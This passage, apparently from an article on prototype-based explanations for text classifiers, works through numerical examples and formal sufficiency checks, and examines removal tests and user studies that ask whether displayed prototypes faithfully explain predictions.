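| a perfect evening | no | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.55 to positive |
| the fish was off | no | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.34 to negative |
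| everything was awful | no | 0.17 | 1.8 | 0.30 to negative |
| the waiters were lovely | no | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.16 to positive |

The negative score is 2.74 and the positive score is 2.49, so the model gives "negative" a probability of only 56%. The displayed prototypes contribute about three quarters of the negative score and none of the positive one. Users see two complaints and no sign that the decision was close. An extra line could show that the other prototypes add 0.64 to the negative score and 2.49 to the positive score.

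The poor choice of text also matters more because the result is close. If the model compared the input with the embedding of "the waiter was rude" instead of the first prototype vector, that prototype would contribute 0.80 instead of 1.10. The negative score would fall to 2.44, and the prediction would become "positive".

A published ProSeNet explanation fails this check. Hong and colleagues trained their own ProSeNet for a survey and showed participants its explanation of a car repair review that begins "Don't go", which the model wrongly classified as positive. The screen lists one positive prototype, which contributes 0.57 (0.732 times 0.784), and two negative ones, which contribute 0.32 and 0.54. Together these favour "negative" by 0.28, so prototypes that were not shown must have reversed the result.

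When a display shows only the top few prototypes, sorting them by contribution instead of similarity leaves out less of the total contribution. In the Proto-Trex explanation for the input about good food and kind service, showing only the three most similar of the four prototypes would omit the review praising Oliver, which accounts for almost half of the four prototypes' combined contribution.

### When the top match fits two classes

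Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) show in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* how a correct top match can still mislead. In their image classification example, which uses invented numbers, a model distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes, each for one part of a bird. The model finds each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the picture, multiplies it by the weights and adds up the results.

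| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, picture A | Similarity, picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Picture A scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model classifies it as a royal penguin. Picture B also scores 115 for royal but 137 for emperor, so the model classifies it as an emperor penguin. A display that shows only the top match would show a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8 for both pictures, so the reason it gives for classifying picture A as royal applies equally to picture B.

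The calculation uses only similarities and weights, so it works the same way for any text classifier whose last layer is a weighted sum of similarities. This includes ProSeNet, proto-lm and Proto-Trex, but not ProtoryNet, where an LSTM processes the similarities.

Soria and colleagues also describe how to find out whether a display contains enough prototypes to guarantee the prediction:

1. Show the most similar prototype. Every hidden prototype must then have a similarity no higher than the lowest one shown.
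2. Choose a rival class and assume the worst case. Hidden prototypes that favour the rival get this maximum, and those that favour the predicted class get zero.
3. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, stop. Otherwise, show the next prototype and repeat.

For picture A, the top match alone is not enough to confirm the prediction of royal, because in the worst case emperor scores 216 and royal 120. Adding the next match, the emperor's neck patch with a similarity of 3, means that no hidden prototype can have a similarity above 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the prediction is certain. A display that lists only supporting evidence would omit this second match, because it is evidence for emperor.

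The restaurant example needs seven of its eight prototypes. With only two on screen, the positive score could be as high as 3.9, compared with 2.1 for negative.

When Soria and colleagues applied the method to ProtoPNet models for seven image datasets, ten prototypes were usually too few. The average number needed was 8.8 for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars and 239.3 for birds. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones, for example 140.6 compared with 12.3 for cars. A high number may therefore indicate an unreliable prediction.

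They conclude that nearly all the standard explanations from these models are misleading. Their test is strict, because its worst case may combine similarities that no real picture or text would produce. If a display fails the test, the prototypes it shows do not guarantee the prediction, but the hidden prototypes may still have had little influence. The sum of the hidden prototypes' contributions measures that influence for the actual input, so it is the more useful number to show users.

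### What removal tests can show

Researchers often support prototype explanations by removing prototypes and measuring how much the model's performance drops. For each test review, Friedrich and colleagues removed the top prototype from Proto-Trex and classified the review again. They measured balanced accuracy on film reviews with two classes.

| Model | All prototypes | Without the top prototype |
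|---|---|---|
| Proto-Trex with SBERT | 80.05% | 69.66% |
| Proto-Trex with GPT-2 | 84.57% | 49.91% |

The GPT-2 version's performance drops to chance. Friedrich and colleagues take the results to confirm that the prototypes contribute faithfully to the classification, which is reasonable for the prototype vectors. But the test doesn't use the displayed texts. Shuffling the texts among the ten prototypes, so that a complaint was displayed for a favourable prototype, would leave every number in the table unchanged.

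The larger drop for GPT-2 does not mean that its display is more accurate. The GPT-2 version uses display-only projection, so its prototype vectors differ from the embeddings of the highlighted words by a distance that the paper does not report. The SBERT version overwrites its vectors, so the displayed text has exactly the embedding that the model uses, yet removing its top prototype causes a smaller drop.

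Redundancy also affects the size of the drop. If two prototypes are nearly identical, either can replace the other, so removing one may change little even if the feature they share determines the prediction. Comparing the drop with the result of removing a random prototype would help to interpret it, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report that result.

Xie and colleagues made such a comparison for proto-lm. They set the weights of the most similar 1% to 50% of prototypes to zero and measured how far the predicted class's score fell, then did the same with the least similar prototypes. On average across four tasks, the score generally fell further as they removed more of the most similar prototypes, and changed relatively little when they removed the least similar ones. This is better evidence that similar prototypes drive the predictions, but it also concerns only the vectors.

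Das and colleagues argue that PROTOTEX's explanations are faithful by design because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. The same distinction applies here, since that layer uses the prototype vectors, and showing the nearest training sentences is a separate step. Encoding those sentences, as in the second check, tests that step.

### What readers did with the displays

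An accurate display can still fail if people misread it. Readers used prototype texts in four studies, but the studies measured different things, so their percentages are not comparable.

#### Agreement about similar texts

Ming and colleagues tested whether texts that ProSeNet scores as similar also seem similar to people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read a restaurant review and chose the prototype with the most similar sentiment. The options were the model's closest prototype, two random ones and "none of the above". Each of the 70 questions received about 12 valid answers, and the most popular answer counted as correct.

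The model's choice was correct in 61.8% of cases in the first round and 68.2% in a second round, held after the researchers replaced or deleted 18 prototypes. Individual workers agreed with the most popular answer 66.7% of the time in the first round and 69.8% in the second, so the model did almost as well as a typical worker.

The improvement suggests that reading a prototype's neighbours and choosing a better text can help, but 6.4 points is small, only four or five of 70 questions. The researchers also excluded questions on which most people chose "none of the above", where the display worked worst. They excluded workers who agreed with the majority less than half the time, too. The study measures agreement about sentiment and does not test whether the texts help people understand a prediction.

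#### Predicting the model's decision

Xie and colleagues asked three workers to predict proto-lm's decisions on 50 examples each from SST-2, which consists of excerpts from film reviews, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The workers saw either the five prototypes most similar to the example, five random prototypes, or words highlighted by another method.

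| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |
| Guided Backprop (highlighted words) | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Integrated Gradients (highlighted words) | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| LIME (highlighted words) | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Most similar prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |

The sample questionnaire weakens this comparison. It prints each matched review's sentiment after the text, and all five reviews in the sample are positive. A worker could answer "positive" by counting the labels, without reading any of the reviews, so the result may not show that the texts explain anything.

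The questions also differ. Participants give the model's decision on the prototype form, but the review's sentiment on the form for the highlighting methods. People who identified the sentiment correctly would still disagree with the model wherever it was wrong. The 2.7-point lead over LIME on SST-2 is four of 150 answers, so either difference between the forms could explain it.

Das and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on a harder task. They asked participants to predict whether PROTOTEX had found propaganda in news sentences, and collected 540 responses about 20 sentences. The model had classified half of these sentences wrongly, and participants were warned about this error rate. Those who saw the five training sentences that represented the most influential prototypes were right 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% for those who saw random sentences.

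The share of participants who said they had no idea was 8% with the prototype sentences and 23.3% with the random ones. Among those who answered, about 54% were right with the prototypes and 56% with the random sentences. The prototypes therefore made people more willing to answer but not more accurate when they did. Accuracy may not have improved because nearly all the prototype sentences come from propaganda prototypes, whatever the model predicts.

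#### Judging the text itself

In another part of the study, participants decided for themselves whether a sentence was propaganda. They were right 59% of the time without help and 44% with random examples. Das and colleagues then grouped the responses to simulate models of different accuracy. When participants saw both the prototype sentences and the model's prediction, they scored 84% if the model was always right, 67% if it was right in three quarters of cases and 26% if it was always wrong. When they saw only the prototype sentences, an always-wrong model still reduced their score to 38%.

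So the sentences persuaded people of wrong answers even without a prediction beside them. A display that matches the model perfectly can do this too, because an accurate account of a wrong decision is still evidence for the wrong answer. Reviewers should include cases the model got wrong when they test a display on readers.

#### Comparing sentences with whole reviews

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people, 42 of whom described themselves as non-technical. Participants answered ten questions for each model, matching inputs to prototypes, which were sentences in ProtoryNet and whole reviews in ProSeNet. Both groups agreed with ProtoryNet's matches significantly more often than with ProSeNet's and rated ProtoryNet's prototypes easier to match.

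Participants then learned how one of the two models works and looked at three of its errors. For each error, they had to identify the unsuitable prototype, and the researchers' judgement counted as the correct answer. Technical users did this better with ProtoryNet, but for non-technical users the difference was not significant.

Hong and colleagues suggest that ProtoryNet's shorter prototypes explain its advantage. The survey cannot confirm this, because the models also use different encoders and match reviews to different prototypes. For the car repair review, ProSeNet's three prototypes are about a supermarket, a coffee shop and fried chicken. It would be difficult to pick out the one unsuitable prototype among these, whatever their length.

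None of these four studies compares different displays of the same model's prototypes. To make that comparison, researchers would keep the model and the inputs fixed and randomly assign readers to see the prototypes as whole texts, sentences or phrases. They would hide the prototypes' labels and ask every group the same question, such as what the model will predict after a specific change to the input.
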